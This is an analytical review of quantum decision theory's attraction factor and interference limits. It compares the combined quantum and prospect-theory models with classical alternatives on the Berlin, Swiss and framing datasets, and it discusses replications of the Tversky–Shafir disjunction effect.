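With $M$ modes, $p$ cannot exceed $Mf$. This limit is stricter than the ordinary rule that probabilities cannot exceed one only when $f$ is below $1/M$. Five independent yes-or-no doubts would create 32 modes, so the limit would matter only for utility factors below about 0.03. For any fixed number of modes, positive interference still shrinks to zero in proportion to $f$, but a modeller who does not know the number of modes cannot say how small $f$ must be before the limit forces this. Favre and colleagues assume two modes, as do Kovalenko and colleagues.

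### The probability of an unresolved event

For a gambler who has not heard the result of a first bet, the two modes are winning and losing. Let $b$ be the probability of having won. The interference term in the chance of accepting a second bet is then

$$2\sqrt{b(1-b)}\;\sqrt{P(A \mid \text{won})\,P(A \mid \text{lost})}\;\cos\theta$$

The invented gambler from the two-path formula accepts 60% of the time after a known win and 50% of the time after a known loss. The next table shows how the predicted effect changes as a win becomes less likely. The last column also accounts for declining, whose interference term must be equal and opposite to the one for accepting and has a lower maximum.

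| Chance of having won | Classical acceptance rate | Largest interference term (cos θ = 1) | Largest term that declining can balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.447 |
| 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.329 | 0.268 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| 0.001 | 0.5001 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The effect fades slowly because interference depends on amplitudes, and an amplitude is the square root of a probability. An event with a probability of 0.01 has an amplitude of 0.1. The maximum interference is twice the product of that amplitude and the amplitude of the likely event, which is close to 1. Making a rare event a hundred times rarer therefore reduces the maximum interference only about tenfold. For this gambler, it falls below one percentage point only when the chance of having won is less than 1 in 8,000.

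Under the classical law of total probability, a one-in-a-thousand chance of having won raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 50.01%. Quantum probability allows a change of up to 2.8 percentage points, about 280 times as much.

The utility factor in the table stays close to 0.5, so the limit $\min(f, 1-f)$ would permit interference of almost 0.5 in every row. The additional fading comes from the factor $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$ in the derivation above. When a win is unlikely, almost all of the classical probability comes through the path for a loss, so $x$ is close to zero. The product $2f\sqrt{x(1-x)}$ is therefore small if $f$ is small or if one path dominates.

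The figures in the table are upper limits, because the theory does not specify how the angle depends on $b$. If the cosine of the angle stayed at −0.3, interference would lower the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points at a 50% chance of having won, 10 points at a 10% chance and 3 points at a 1% chance. Classical models can produce a different pattern. In Nasu and Maruyama's model, the effect comes from people who are unsure which result to expect. Suppose the share of such people were 80% when $b = 0.5$ and shrank in proportion to $b(1-b)$. Their lower acceptance rate of 35% would reduce the overall rate by 16 points at a 50% chance, but by only half a point at a 1% chance. An experiment that varied the odds of the first bet could distinguish these two versions. It would not distinguish quantum from classical models in general, since the modeller chooses both the constant angle and the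 share of unsure people.

$b$ describes the gambler's state of mind, in which a stated chance of 1% may count for more than 1%. If people weighted that chance as Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function weights an outcome probability, it would count as about 5.5%, and the ceiling would rise from 0.089 to 0.20. Interference would then fade even more slowly as the stated odds became more extreme.

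The prediction also depends on how finely the modeller divides the unlikely event. Suppose the first bet was a raffle with a 1% chance of winning a prize. If the modeller treats winning as a single mode, interference can lower the acceptance rate by at most 9 percentage points. If there are ten different prizes, each with a 0.1% probability, and the modeller treats each as a separate mode, the maximum rises to 29 points. The law of total probability gives an acceptance rate of 50.1% either way, as long as the gambler would react identically to every prize. Quantum decision theory has no rule for deciding whether "winning a prize" is one mode or ten.

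### The probability of an outcome within a gamble

The predicted effect need not shrink when the stated odds of a payoff are extreme. A 1% chance of 5,000 has the same expected value as a sure 50. If the utility factor comes from expected values, as in the 2018 paper by Yukalov and Sornette, both options have $f = 0.5$, and $q$ can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The same is true for a 0.01% chance of 500,000. The modes in this theory concern the person's hesitation, so the 1% is not the probability of a mode and affects $f$ only through the value of the gamble.

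The quarter law therefore predicts a large effect here, but the published sign rules give it opposite directions. The 2014 rule makes any gamble less attractive than a sure gain, so it predicts that 25% of people take the gamble. The later scores make the gamble more attractive, at about 5,116 against 500 for the sure gain with a base of 10, and about 5,173 against 1,500 with a base of 30, so they predict 75%. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox, where the gamble had a 1% chance of paying nothing, the measured attraction factor was −0.32, so an extreme outcome probability does not rule out a large $q$.

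When prospect theory supplies the utility factor, outcome probabilities also pass through the weighting function. With the fitted values of the combined model, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.10. The utility factor of a 1% chance of 100 against a sure 1 is then 0.62, so the attraction factor can be at most 0.38. For a 1% chance of 5,000 against a sure 50, the same parameters give $f = 0.9994$, so the attraction factor can be at most 0.0006. This second result is an extrapolation, because the experiment had no payoffs above 100. Both gambles have the same 1% chance of winning, so it is the stakes and the formula for $f$ that make the second limit hundreds of times tighter.

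Extreme odds and extreme utility factors can easily coincide in an experiment. In the Swiss data, the gamble always paid CHF 50, the chance of winning ranged from 5% to 90%, and the sure amount never exceeded CHF 49. Under the ratio rule, a utility factor of 0.1 or less requires a sure amount at least nine times the expected value of the gamble, which was possible only when the chance of winning was 5% or 10%. Favre and colleagues grouped choices by utility factor, so a 10% chance against CHF 45 and a 5% chance against CHF 22 fell into the same group. This grouping suits the theory, but researchers cannot tell from such data whether people refuse the gamble because it is worth so little or because winning is so unlikely. A better design would also vary the size of the prize, so that a likely gamble could have a low utility factor.

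Some other quantum models let the outcomes of a gamble interfere. In La Mura's projective expected utility, the cross terms link one outcome with another. The size of each outcome's amplitude is the square root of its probability, so the cross terms fade with that square root, as they do with the event probability above. Whether quantum effects are predicted to vanish at extreme probabilities therefore depends on the model.

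### What happens to the quarter law?

The quarter law's average size of 1/4 conflicts with the limit whenever $f$ is below 0.25 or above 0.75. For an unattractive option with $f = 0.1$, it would give a choice probability of −0.15. Favre and colleagues truncate such results, replacing any below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Yukalov does the same in his non-quantum version.

Truncation keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but it does not enforce the two-mode limit. The third and fourth columns of the following table show the attraction factor that remains after truncation.

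| $f$ | Two-mode limit on the size of $q$ | $q$ of an unattractive option | $q$ of an attractive option | Average size of $q$ if it is uniform within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.25 | +0.10 | 0.05 |

The truncated law makes interference fade as $f$ approaches zero for an unattractive option, but not for an attractive one. It gives an attractive option with $f = 0.01$ a choice probability of 26%, which interference could produce only with at least 26 modes. The law is therefore incompatible with the two-mode derivation that Favre and colleagues present in the same paper.

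The quantum formula never needs truncation, because its results always lie between 0 and 1. A negative number appears only because the modeller inserted a fixed $q$ without checking whether any pair of paths could produce it.

Truncation also affects how researchers measure interference. Favre and colleagues reason that if nobody chooses an option with $f = 0.1$, the true $q$ could be −0.1 or anything lower, because truncation would hide the difference. They therefore exclude from their averages any choice with an observed share of exactly 0 or 1. Under the two-mode formula, however, a choice probability of zero means that $q$ is exactly −0.1, so excluding these cases discards information about the choices in which the limit can be tightest.

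Truncation also implies sharp boundaries. If people find the gamble unattractive, nobody should take it once the sure amount exceeds three times the gamble's expected value. A 10% chance of CHF 50 has an expected value of CHF 5, so the predicted share of people choosing it is zero when the alternative is a sure CHF 16, and slightly above 1% when the alternative is a sure CHF 14.

The last column of the table takes a different approach, and its figures are a new calculation rather than a published result. It keeps the quarter law's assumption of complete ignorance but applies it only to values of $q$ that two modes can produce. If every value between $-\min(f, 1-f)$ and $+\min(f, 1-f)$ is equally likely, the average size is half the limit:

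$$\overline{|q|} = \frac{\min(f,\ 1-f)}{2}$$

The predicted average size of the quantum effect is 1/4 only when the utility factor $f$ is 0.5. Across choices whose utility factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/8. These values depend on how ignorance is modeled. If the angle is uniformly random and the two paths contribute equally, the average size at $f = 0.5$ is 0.32 instead of 0.25.

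The limit itself does not depend on such assumptions. Since $\min(f, 1-f)$ averages exactly 1/4 over evenly spread utility factors, the two-mode theory can reach the quarter law's value for such a set only if interference is as strong as possible in every choice. The quarter law would then describe the maximum average rather than a typical value. It can describe a typical value if most utility factors are near 0.5, as they are in Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

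The refined value of $(1+\nu)/6$, where $\nu$ is the share of nearly tied choices, does not remove the conflict. Even at its minimum of 1/6, an unattractive option with $f = 0.1$ gets a choice probability of −0.07 before truncation. The refined value is also the same for every choice in a set, including the lopsided ones.

The non-quantum midpoint derivation in Yukalov and Yukalova's 2026 paper, which Yukalov also used in 2022, predicts that the boost for attractive options grows as $f$ approaches zero. If $f$ is 0.01, the midpoints are −0.005 and +0.495, so an almost worthless option that people find attractive would get the largest boost. The derivation keeps the fading that follows from ordinary probability but provides no reason for positive interference to fade near $f = 0$.

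The smooth formula of Kovalenko and colleagues respects the two-mode limit because it multiplies $\min(f, 1-f)$ by a number between −1 and 1. Yukalov objects that this number is zero when the two options have equal utility, although the hardest choices often show the largest attraction factors. The fitted model uses different utility measures for $f$ and $q$, so interference need not vanish in the middle of the range. For an even chance of winning or losing 100, it gives a utility factor of about 0.48 and an attraction factor of −0.30. The objection does apply to options that are equal on the second measure, such as two gambles without losses, for which the fitted $q$ is almost zero whatever $f$ is.

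### Interference can vanish at moderate probabilities

Quantum decision theory also includes cases in which $q$ is zero although $f$ is 0.5. Yukalov and Sornette base these on Niels Bohr's correspondence principle, according to which quantum theory must reduce to classical theory when quantum effects become negligible. In a 2013 paper, Yukalov and Sornette express it as

$$p \to f \quad \text{when} \quad q \to 0$$

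The principle identifies the classical limit but does not specify what causes it or how quickly it is reached. In particular, it does not imply that $q$ vanishes when a probability is extreme. *Role of information in decision making of social agents* (2015) describes the limit in psychological terms, stating that classical decision theory applies when decisions depend only on objective information about utility, not on biases or emotions.

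The simplest case of this limit is a choice made without hesitation. There is then only one mode, so $(M-1)f$ is zero and there is no second path to interfere with the first. Yukalov and Sornette (2013) accordingly assign zero interference to a simple event (one that does not combine several events), a union of mutually exclusive simple events, and a combination in which every part is definite.

Hesitation changes the choice only if it favours one option over the other. Suppose a person's leaning towards the gamble or the sure amount is independent of whether they trust the experimenter, which physicists call an unentangled state. If both options also involve the same mixture of trust and doubt, interference multiplies their classical probabilities by the same factor. If those probabilities, called utility factors, are 0.6 and 0.4, a factor of 0.7 turns them into 0.42 and 0.28. The two probabilities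 must add up to 1, so the modeller divides each by their total of 0.70 and gets back 0.6 and 0.4.

Yukalov and Sornette use the word "entangled" in two ways. In 2013 they call an event entangled if it combines a definite choice with unresolved alternatives. By their 2008 definition, which is the standard one in physics, the state of such a prospect is not entangled, because it is a product of the choice and the hesitation. The choice depends on whether the person's own state links the two.

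Information can reduce interference without changing the value of the options. In *Quantum probability and quantum decision making*, Yukalov and Sornette propose that the attraction factor declines approximately exponentially with the amount of additional information $\mu$:

$$q(\mu) \approx q(0)\,e^{-\mu/\mu_c}$$

The constant $\mu_c$ is the amount of information that reduces $q$ to about 37% of its initial size. For the choice between a 40% chance of CHF 50 and a sure CHF 20, with $f = 0.5$ and $q = -0.25$, the predicted share taking the gamble starts at 25%. It rises to 41% after $\mu_c$ of information, 47% after $2\mu_c$ and 49% after $3\mu_c$. This change does not require extreme probabilities. Yukalov and Sornette do not give a value for $\mu_c$ in advance, so an experimenter can predict the direction of the change but not how much information it takes.

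The decay has been used to explain preference reversals, in which people choose program B at first and then prefer program A after learning what the programs cost. If A has $f = 0.6$ and $q = -0.25$, only 35% choose it initially, and it becomes the majority choice once the size of $q$ falls below 0.1. But learning the costs also changes how much each program is worth. The formula holds $f$ constant, so the reversal could be an ordinary response to a change in value.

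Yukalov and Sornette had allowed for the opposite effect in 2008. Under the heading "Less is More", they argued that additional information can complicate a choice and increase uncertainty, which lowers the attraction factor of the best option. Nothing in their argument stops that factor from becoming strongly negative, but the later exponential formula only lets $q$ approach zero. The two accounts can be reconciled if "information" in the later formula means information that clarifies the choice, but that would make the decay true by definition.

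Yukalov and Yukalova apply a similar exponential to groups whose members learn about each other's choices. The exponent grows with the difference between one person's choice probabilities and those of the others. If one person takes a gamble with a probability of 0.25 and another with a probability of 0.40, a single exchange at an interaction strength of 1 reduces the first person's attraction factor, $q$, by about 5%. People with identical probabilities learn nothing from each other in this model, so their $q$ would stay the same however long they talked. If people accumulate everything they have learned, $q$ can only shrink. If they remember only the latest exchange, the exponent depends on their current disagreement, so $q$ returns towards its initial value as they come to agree.

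According to *Role of collective information in networks of quantum operating agents* (2022), many experiments have shown that the disjunction effect weakens when people have time to exchange information. A classical learning model would also predict this if discussion helps people see that they would make the same choice after either result. Varying the event probability $b$ would be a more specific test, because for each value of $b$ the two-path formula limits the effect to a maximum that depends only on the two acceptance rates measured among informed people.

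## Does the combined model predict choices between gambles better than prospect theory alone?

Adding an attraction factor to prospect theory modestly improves its predictions of group choices, mostly for pairs of gambles in which every payoff is a loss. For individual choices, it gives about one more correct prediction in a hundred. Four studies are relevant, but two share their data and another did not use prospect theory.

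### Attraction or ordinary risk aversion?

The study by Favre and colleagues is the one that did not use prospect theory. In it, 27 people chose 200 times between a chance of CHF 50 and a sure amount, and each received the payoff of one randomly selected decision. When the expected values were equal, the measured attraction factor was −0.29. Its average size was lower for the pooled group (0.17) than when Favre and colleagues averaged within each person first (0.21), partly because one person's positive values cancel another's negative ones in the pool.

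Chance inflates the per-person figure. One participant whose results Favre and colleagues plot faced between 1 and 16 choices at each utility factor. Someone with no interference would take the gamble half the time when $f$ is 0.5, but over four such choices, the observed share would often differ from 0.5 by luck. Once unanimous cases are excluded, as in Favre and colleagues' analysis, the average size of this person's measured $q$ would be 0.14, although the true value is zero.

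The exclusion also affects some people more than others. One participant seems to have calculated the expected values and consistently chosen the higher one, so the rule removes most of that person's choices. Another chose the sure amount until the gamble was worth far more, and a third often seemed to choose at random. Favre and colleagues concede that the quarter law describes individuals poorly, and it fits perhaps one of the four participants they show.

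The average size of $q$ can also hide differences between groups. The 14 men switched from the sure amount to the gamble at utility factors between about 0.50 and 0.55, and the 13 women between about 0.55 and 0.66. The men's and women's attraction factors differed significantly ($p = 0.02$), but their pooled average sizes were 0.19 and 0.20.

The main problem is that the utility factor was a ratio of expected values. Someone who dislikes risk for the reasons Bernoulli gave takes the gamble less often than this ratio, and $q = p - f$ treats the difference as attraction. For example, a 40% chance of CHF 50 has the same expected value as a sure CHF 20, so the utility factor is 0.5. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and a logistic steepness of 0.55, prospect theory predicts that 21% take the gamble, which gives an "attraction factor" of −0.29 without any interference. The steepness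 was chosen to match the data, so this does not confirm prospect theory, but it shows that the measured value is not evidence against it.

### Group choices in the Berlin experiment

To test the attraction factor against prospect theory, Kovalenko and colleagues fitted both to the same choices. In each of two sessions at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, 142 participants chose between the gambles in the same 91 pairs. In 35 pairs all payoffs were gains, in 25 all were losses, and 31 mixed the two. At the end, each participant played out one of the gambles they had chosen.

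Kovalenko and colleagues fitted logit-CPT and the combined model to the first session and used the fitted values to predict the second. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and observed share choosing a gamble, summed over all pairs.

| Pairs of gambles | Session 1, logit-CPT | Session 1, combined | Session 2, logit-CPT | Session 2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 91 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
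| 35 with gains only | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 25 with losses only | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 31 mixed | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The drop from 0.76 to 0.59 means the typical error for a pair fell from about 9 percentage points to 8. The loss-only pairs, about a quarter of the total, account for 0.13 of the 0.17 improvement. In the mixed pairs, most of the improvement from the first session disappeared in the second, which suggests the combined model had partly fitted noise there.

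Some error is unavoidable, because 142 people answering again will not produce exactly the same shares. The average reversal rate of 29% gives a rough estimate of this error. If each person has a fixed choice probability, the variance of a single answer is half the reversal rate, or 0.145. The variance of a share based on 142 people is then about 0.001, which adds up to 0.09 over 91 pairs. Logit-CPT therefore had about 0.67 of avoidable error, and the attraction factor removed a quarter of it.

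The second session was also an easy test because it used the same people and the same gambles. If choice probabilities had stayed constant, reusing the first session's shares as predictions would have given an expected error of about 0.19, far below that of either model. The design does not test whether a model can predict choices between gambles that nobody has tried yet, which is what makes a theory useful. A model whose formula happens to suit these 91 pairs will do well in both sessions.

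### Choice reversals and the ceiling on predictions

At the individual level, the combined model correctly predicted 74% of second-session choices, compared with 73% for prospect theory alone, a gain of about one choice per person. Kovalenko and colleagues argue that there was little room for improvement, because choice is probabilistic and so even a perfect theory would often be wrong.

If a person takes gamble $A$ with the same probability $p$ each time, they reverse their choice with probability $2p(1-p)$. The best prediction is always the more likely gamble, which is correct with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. For $p = 0.8$, the person reverses 32% of the time, and no forecaster can be right more than 80% of the time on average.

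Kovalenko and colleagues calculated this limit for each participant, using the choice probabilities from the combined model. For 80 of the 142 participants, the chance of predicting more than 85% of the answers was below 5%. The expected average success rate was 75%, and the observed rate was 74%. The expected and observed distributions of success rates across participants did not differ significantly ($p = 0.25$).

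This agreement shows that the model's probabilities are roughly accurate on average, but another model might still do better. A model that gave every choice a probability of 50% would also match its own ceiling, because it would imply a ceiling of 50% and be right about half the time.

The rate at which people reverse their choices limits how well those choices can be predicted, whichever model is used. If every choice had the same reversal rate of 29%, $p$ would be 0.82 and the ceiling 82%. If instead 58% of the choices were coin tosses and the rest certain, the reversal rate would still be 29%, but the ceiling would be 71%. The true ceiling lies between these figures, provided that people answer independently each time. A success rate of 74% may therefore be close to the limit, or up to 8 percentage points below it.

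Simple rules predict choices almost as well as the combined model. Predicting that people will repeat their first answer is right 71% of the time. Predicting that everyone takes the more popular gamble is right about 72% of the time, judging from how often participants sided with the majority. Prospect theory is one or two percentage points more accurate than these rules, and including the attraction factor adds one more point.

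After the single-group formula predicted too many reversals, Kovalenko and colleagues also fitted the reversal formula to two groups, "majoritarians" and "contrarians". In this fit, the two groups take the majority option about 85% and 49% of the time. But the groups identified from people's actual answers took it 76% and 61% of the time. The improved fit therefore relies on groups that differ more than the real ones. People may instead disagree about particular gambles, which a single tendency to follow the majority cannot capture.

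### Is the improvement statistically secure?

Kovalenko and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the combined model's better fit justified its two extra parameters. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the choices people made. Its logarithm is negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. Ferro fitted the same data and reports log-likelihoods of −7,431.5 for logit-CPT and −7,371.9 for the combined model. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 119.2. According to Wilks's theorem, if the extra parameters were useless, this statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceed 6 only 5% of the time.

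The theorem does not apply here because it requires the simpler model to correspond to one value of each extra parameter. Setting $a$ to zero removes the attraction factor and leaves logit-CPT, whatever the value of $\eta$. Setting $\eta$ to zero does the same, whatever the value of $a$, because every gamble then has a utility of zero. Searching for the best $\eta$ gives the combined model many chances to fit noise, which the standard test does not properly account for. Ferro writes that one can "safely" use the theorem, but does not discuss this problem.

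A valid alternative is to simulate choices from the fitted logit-CPT model many times, fit both models to each simulated set, and count how often the statistic reaches 119. It would almost certainly never do so, because even if the search over $\eta$ were equivalent to 1,000 separate tests, the probability of such a large value would be around $10^{-23}$. So although the test is wrong in principle, this flaw alone doesn't overturn its result.

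A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the 12,922 answers as independent choices by one average person, but they came from 142 people who each gave 91 answers. Someone who fears large losses will show it in many of those answers. Resampling whole people instead of single answers would account for this dependence, which would have to shrink the statistic about twentyfold to make it insignificant. That is unlikely, because the second-session answers of 65% of the participants had a higher likelihood under the combined model. If the models were equally good, a majority of that size would occur less than one time in a thousand.

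With so many answers, however, a tiny improvement can be highly statistically significant. The geometric mean of the probability given to the chosen gamble was 56.3% for logit-CPT and 56.5% for the combined model. The combined model predicted more choices correctly than logit-CPT for 49% of the participants and fewer for 35%, and the two tied for 16%. A sign test on those counts gives a $p$-value of about 0.08.

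Another limitation of the individual fits is that they use the group's values of $a$ and $\eta$ for everyone. Kovalenko and colleagues therefore compared the two models' likelihoods directly, with no penalty for extra parameters. The shared values were estimated from the participants' own first-session answers, so some penalty is warranted, but it would be small because the two parameters are spread over 142 people. Sharing the values has a larger effect on interpretation. For any pair of gambles, $\tanh(a(U_A - U_B))$ is the same for everyone, so people's attraction factors differ only through $\min(f, 1-f)$. The fits therefore cannot show that some people experience stronger interference than others.

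The published individual log-likelihoods are also hard to interpret. In the second session they average −99.31 for logit-CPT and −98.34 for the combined model, both worse than the −63 that a model would score by giving each option a 50% chance on all 91 answers. The figures may include a penalty for unusual parameter values, or they may be twice the log-likelihood. If both use the same convention, the order of the two models is unaffected.

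### Changing the classical part

Ferro tested whether the attraction factor also helps when the utility factor comes from rank-dependent utility, which values final wealth instead of gains and losses. The comparison later appeared in the journal article *Quantum decision theory augments rank-dependent expected utility and cumulative prospect theory* (Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette, 2021). Ferro used the same 142 people and 91 pairs as the earlier study and adapted that team's computer code, so the comparison is not an independent replication of the earlier result. The table shows Ferro's second-session errors, measured as before.

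| Classical part | All pairs, without $q$ | All pairs, with $q$ | Loss-only pairs, without $q$ | Loss-only pairs, with $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent, one-parameter utility | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Rank-dependent, two-parameter utility | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Adding the attraction factor reduced the error in every case. The rank-dependent model with the two-parameter utility function and an attraction factor performed about as well as plain prospect theory, which has two fewer parameters.

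A significant test does not confirm the interpretation of $q$, as the first row shows. The likelihood-ratio test there favoured including the attraction factor, with a $p$-value of about $8 \times 10^{-11}$. But $a$ is negative in that model, and its attraction factor slightly favours gambles with large possible losses, so the test cannot have detected a fear of ruin.

Prospect theory explained individuals' first-session choices better than the one-parameter rank-dependent model did (76% correct against 74%), but both predicted 73% of second-session choices correctly. The average log-likelihood in the second session was −97.48 for the rank-dependent model without an attraction factor and −98.34 for prospect theory with one. If these scores are comparable, a classical model with fewer parameters predicted individuals better than the combined model did. This suggests that prospect theory had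 fitted some of the noise in people's first answers.

Ferro and colleagues conclude that the attraction factor plays a key role in describing individual behaviour, because quantum versions described most participants. Their method favours this outcome. The first step picks the classical or quantum version of each model, whichever has the higher likelihood, however small the margin. Only the second step tests for a significant difference, and it compares the rank-dependent winner with the prospect-theory winner. For the rank-dependent models, the quantum version won for 55% of participants in the second session. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

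The second step often could not separate the two families. A test that compares a model's average advantage per choice with how much that advantage varies was inconclusive for 70% to 80% of participants. A test that counts the choices on which each model does better was inconclusive for 40% to 45%. No participant whom the counting test clearly classified switched between the rank-dependent and prospect-theory families from one session to the next, but 19% switched between the classical and quantum versions of the rank-dependent model. Whether people think in terms of final wealth or of gains and losses therefore seems to be a more stable trait than whether they show interference.

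### Framing and time pressure

Zhang and Kjellström tested their attraction factor for framing, time pressure, memory and need on data from two experiments by Adele Diederich and colleagues. In the first experiment, 19 people made 960 choices each, and in the second, 55 people made 624 each. Zhang and Kjellström split the choices at random into six parts, fitted each model to five of them and used it to predict the sixth.

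| Influences in the attraction factor | Correct predictions, first experiment | Correct predictions, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| Framing and time limit | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| Result of the previous gamble | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Points still needed | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| All of these | 81.2% | 72.4% |

These improvements are much larger than the one point that Kovalenko and colleagues found. But the utility factor does not depend on the frame, so a model without an attraction factor has to give "Keep 40" and "Lose 60" the same probability. Any model that uses the frame can do better, whether or not it is derived from quantum theory. Zhang and Kjellström also fitted a version of prospect theory whose reference point was the expected value of the gamble, and it did worse than all of their quantum models. They did not fit a version in which the frame sets the reference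 point, which is how a prospect theorist would explain framing.

The comparison with machine-learning methods is fairer, since those methods had the same information. In the first experiment, the full quantum model predicted 81.2% of the choices, against 80.0% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A small neural network did worse. The quantum model's lead of 1.2 points over the random forest is modest, given that its own accuracy varied by about 0.8 points. The random split also made the task easier. Each participant in the first experiment saw each of 40 choices 24 times, so the models had nearly always been trained on the same choice.

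The extra term in the "points still needed" row raised accuracy by 2.6 points in the first experiment and 1.4 in the second. If the program follows the published formula, the gap to the target score cancels, so the term achieved this without using any information about need. In that case, the plain utility factor was missing something about risk that a more flexible classical formula might have supplied.

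### Interference or a better account of losses?

Much of the combined model's advantage in the Berlin data may come from comparing it with a weak version of prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version allows different exponents and weighting curves for gains and losses, but the logit-CPT model that Kovalenko and colleagues fitted uses the same exponent and weighting curve for both. Its only separate parameter for losses, $\lambda$, can make predicted choices more consistent in loss-only pairs, but it cannot increase the predicted aversion to the largest loss. The attraction factor adds two parameters that act almost entirely on large losses, so it improves the predictions most where logit-CPT is least flexible.

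Ferro's results suggest that a classical theory can close part of the gap between prospect theory and the combined model. On loss-only pairs, the second-session error was 0.26 for logit-CPT, 0.19 for the one-parameter rank-dependent model without an attraction factor, and 0.13 for the combined model. The rank-dependent model therefore achieved about half of the improvement by valuing final wealth instead of losses. It is not better overall, because its error on gains was 0.47, against 0.29 for prospect theory. A classical model could treat gains as prospect theory does and losses differently.

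Even the small improvement on gain-only pairs is an indirect effect of interference, since the fitted attraction factor $q$ changes the choice probability there by less than half a percentage point. Once $q$ accounts for large losses, the parameters of the utility factor no longer have to balance the fit to gains against the fit to losses, so they fit the gains slightly better. Any extra term for large losses could have the same effect.

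None of the four studies fitted the classical model that puts the same second utility inside the logistic rule, without the $\min(f, 1-f)$ limit. If the combined model predicted better than this classical model, the improvement would be due to the limit. The studies also did not give prospect theory a separate exponent and weighting curve for losses.

No independent group appears to have tested the combined model in 2025 or 2026. Yukalov and Yukalova still assign an attraction factor of plus or minus 0.25 to each gamble and judge the theory by its average agreement with the data. They conclude that the choices rule out classical expected utility theory, but that comparison doesn't test prospect theory. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a stricter method for a different kind of risky choice, fitting models to 80% of the data and scoring them on the remaining 20%. Prospect-theory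 models scored better than heuristics and utility models, though the researchers still found the predictions unsatisfactory.

*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), a review, identifies flexibility as a central weakness of quantum models of decision making, because a flexible model can fit existing data without making distinctive predictions. It recommends preregistering predictions of new data and using comparisons that penalize flexibility. The Berlin results make such a test straightforward. Researchers could fit the combined model, the rival with the second utility inside the logistic rule, and a fuller version of prospect theory to the existing 91 pairs, then publish predictions for new pairs with large losses before anyone makes a choice. The new pairs should have utility factors near 0.1 or 0.9 as well as near 0.5, because the combined model and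 the rival make different predictions about how much the fear of a large loss can shift choices when utility already strongly favors one gamble.

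## Do experiments with unresolved uncertainty support interference?

When someone chooses between two gambles, the unresolved event in quantum decision theory is a hesitation that nobody can observe. If the event is a coin toss instead, the experimenter can have people make the same decision after learning that they won, after learning that they lost, and without learning the result. Their choices supply every term of the two-path formula except the angle.

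### The two-stage gamble

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked 98 people to imagine they had just played a game with an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, and asked whether they would play it again. Each person answered three versions over two and a half weeks. After a win, 69% would play again, and after a loss 59% would, but only 36% would when they did not know the result.

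If people regard the first game as a fair coin toss, the law of total probability predicts a share of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64. The implied interference term is

$$0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28$$

For accepting, the two-path formula limits the size of the interference term to 2√(0.345 × 0.295) ≈ 0.638, so a term of −0.28 requires cos θ ≈ −0.44, an angle of about 116 degrees. For declining, the classical part is 0.36 and the interference term is +0.28. The maximum is 0.357, so the cosine must be about 0.79. The formula permits both cosines because they lie between −1 and 1.

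Yukalov and Sornette cite this result in support of the quarter law. With an attraction factor of −0.25 for acting under uncertainty, their theory predicts an acceptance rate of 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 without fitting an angle. Tversky and Shafir also ran a version with three separate groups of 71 people, who accepted 69%, 57% and 38% of the time, which implies a term of exactly −0.25. But the data were already well known when Yukalov and Sornette proposed the law, and they do not measure the term precisely. With 98 people, sampling error alone makes the first result compatible with a term of any size from about 0.16 to 0.40.

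Tversky and Shafir themselves proposed an explanation based on prospect theory, without interference. In their account, people who know the result of the first game add it to the payoffs of the second, while people who don't know it judge the second game on its own. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and leaves the even odds unweighted.

| What the person knows | Value of playing again | Value of stopping | Difference |
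|---|---|---|---|
| Won 200 | 126 | 106 | +20 |
| Lost 100 | −90 | −129 | +39 |
| Nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Someone with these values plays after a win, because they stay ahead whatever happens, and after a loss, because the game offers a chance to recover. If they do not know the result, they face an ordinary bet, and loss aversion makes them refuse. Tversky and Shafir argue that people have a different reason to play after each result, and that those who do not know the result often fail to think through both cases. In a further test, 87 people saw all three versions on one page. The gap disappeared, and they accepted the game with an unknown result more often than either of the others.

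### Does the effect replicate?

Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, tested the gamble with the original stakes converted into Austrian schillings, with lower stakes, with the same people answering every version, and with real money, and found no significant disjunction effect in any of these experiments.

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, followed the original procedure closely with 890 people recruited online. They measured how strongly choices depended on what people knew, on a scale where 0 means no relation. For the gamble, the value was 0.26 in the original study and 0.11 in the replication, with a confidence interval that included zero. They did reproduce another of Tversky and Shafir's results, in which people who do not yet know an exam result pay to postpone a decision about a vacation (0.30, against 0.22 originally). That problem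 offers a third option, waiting, so it provides little evidence about interference between two paths to the same choice.

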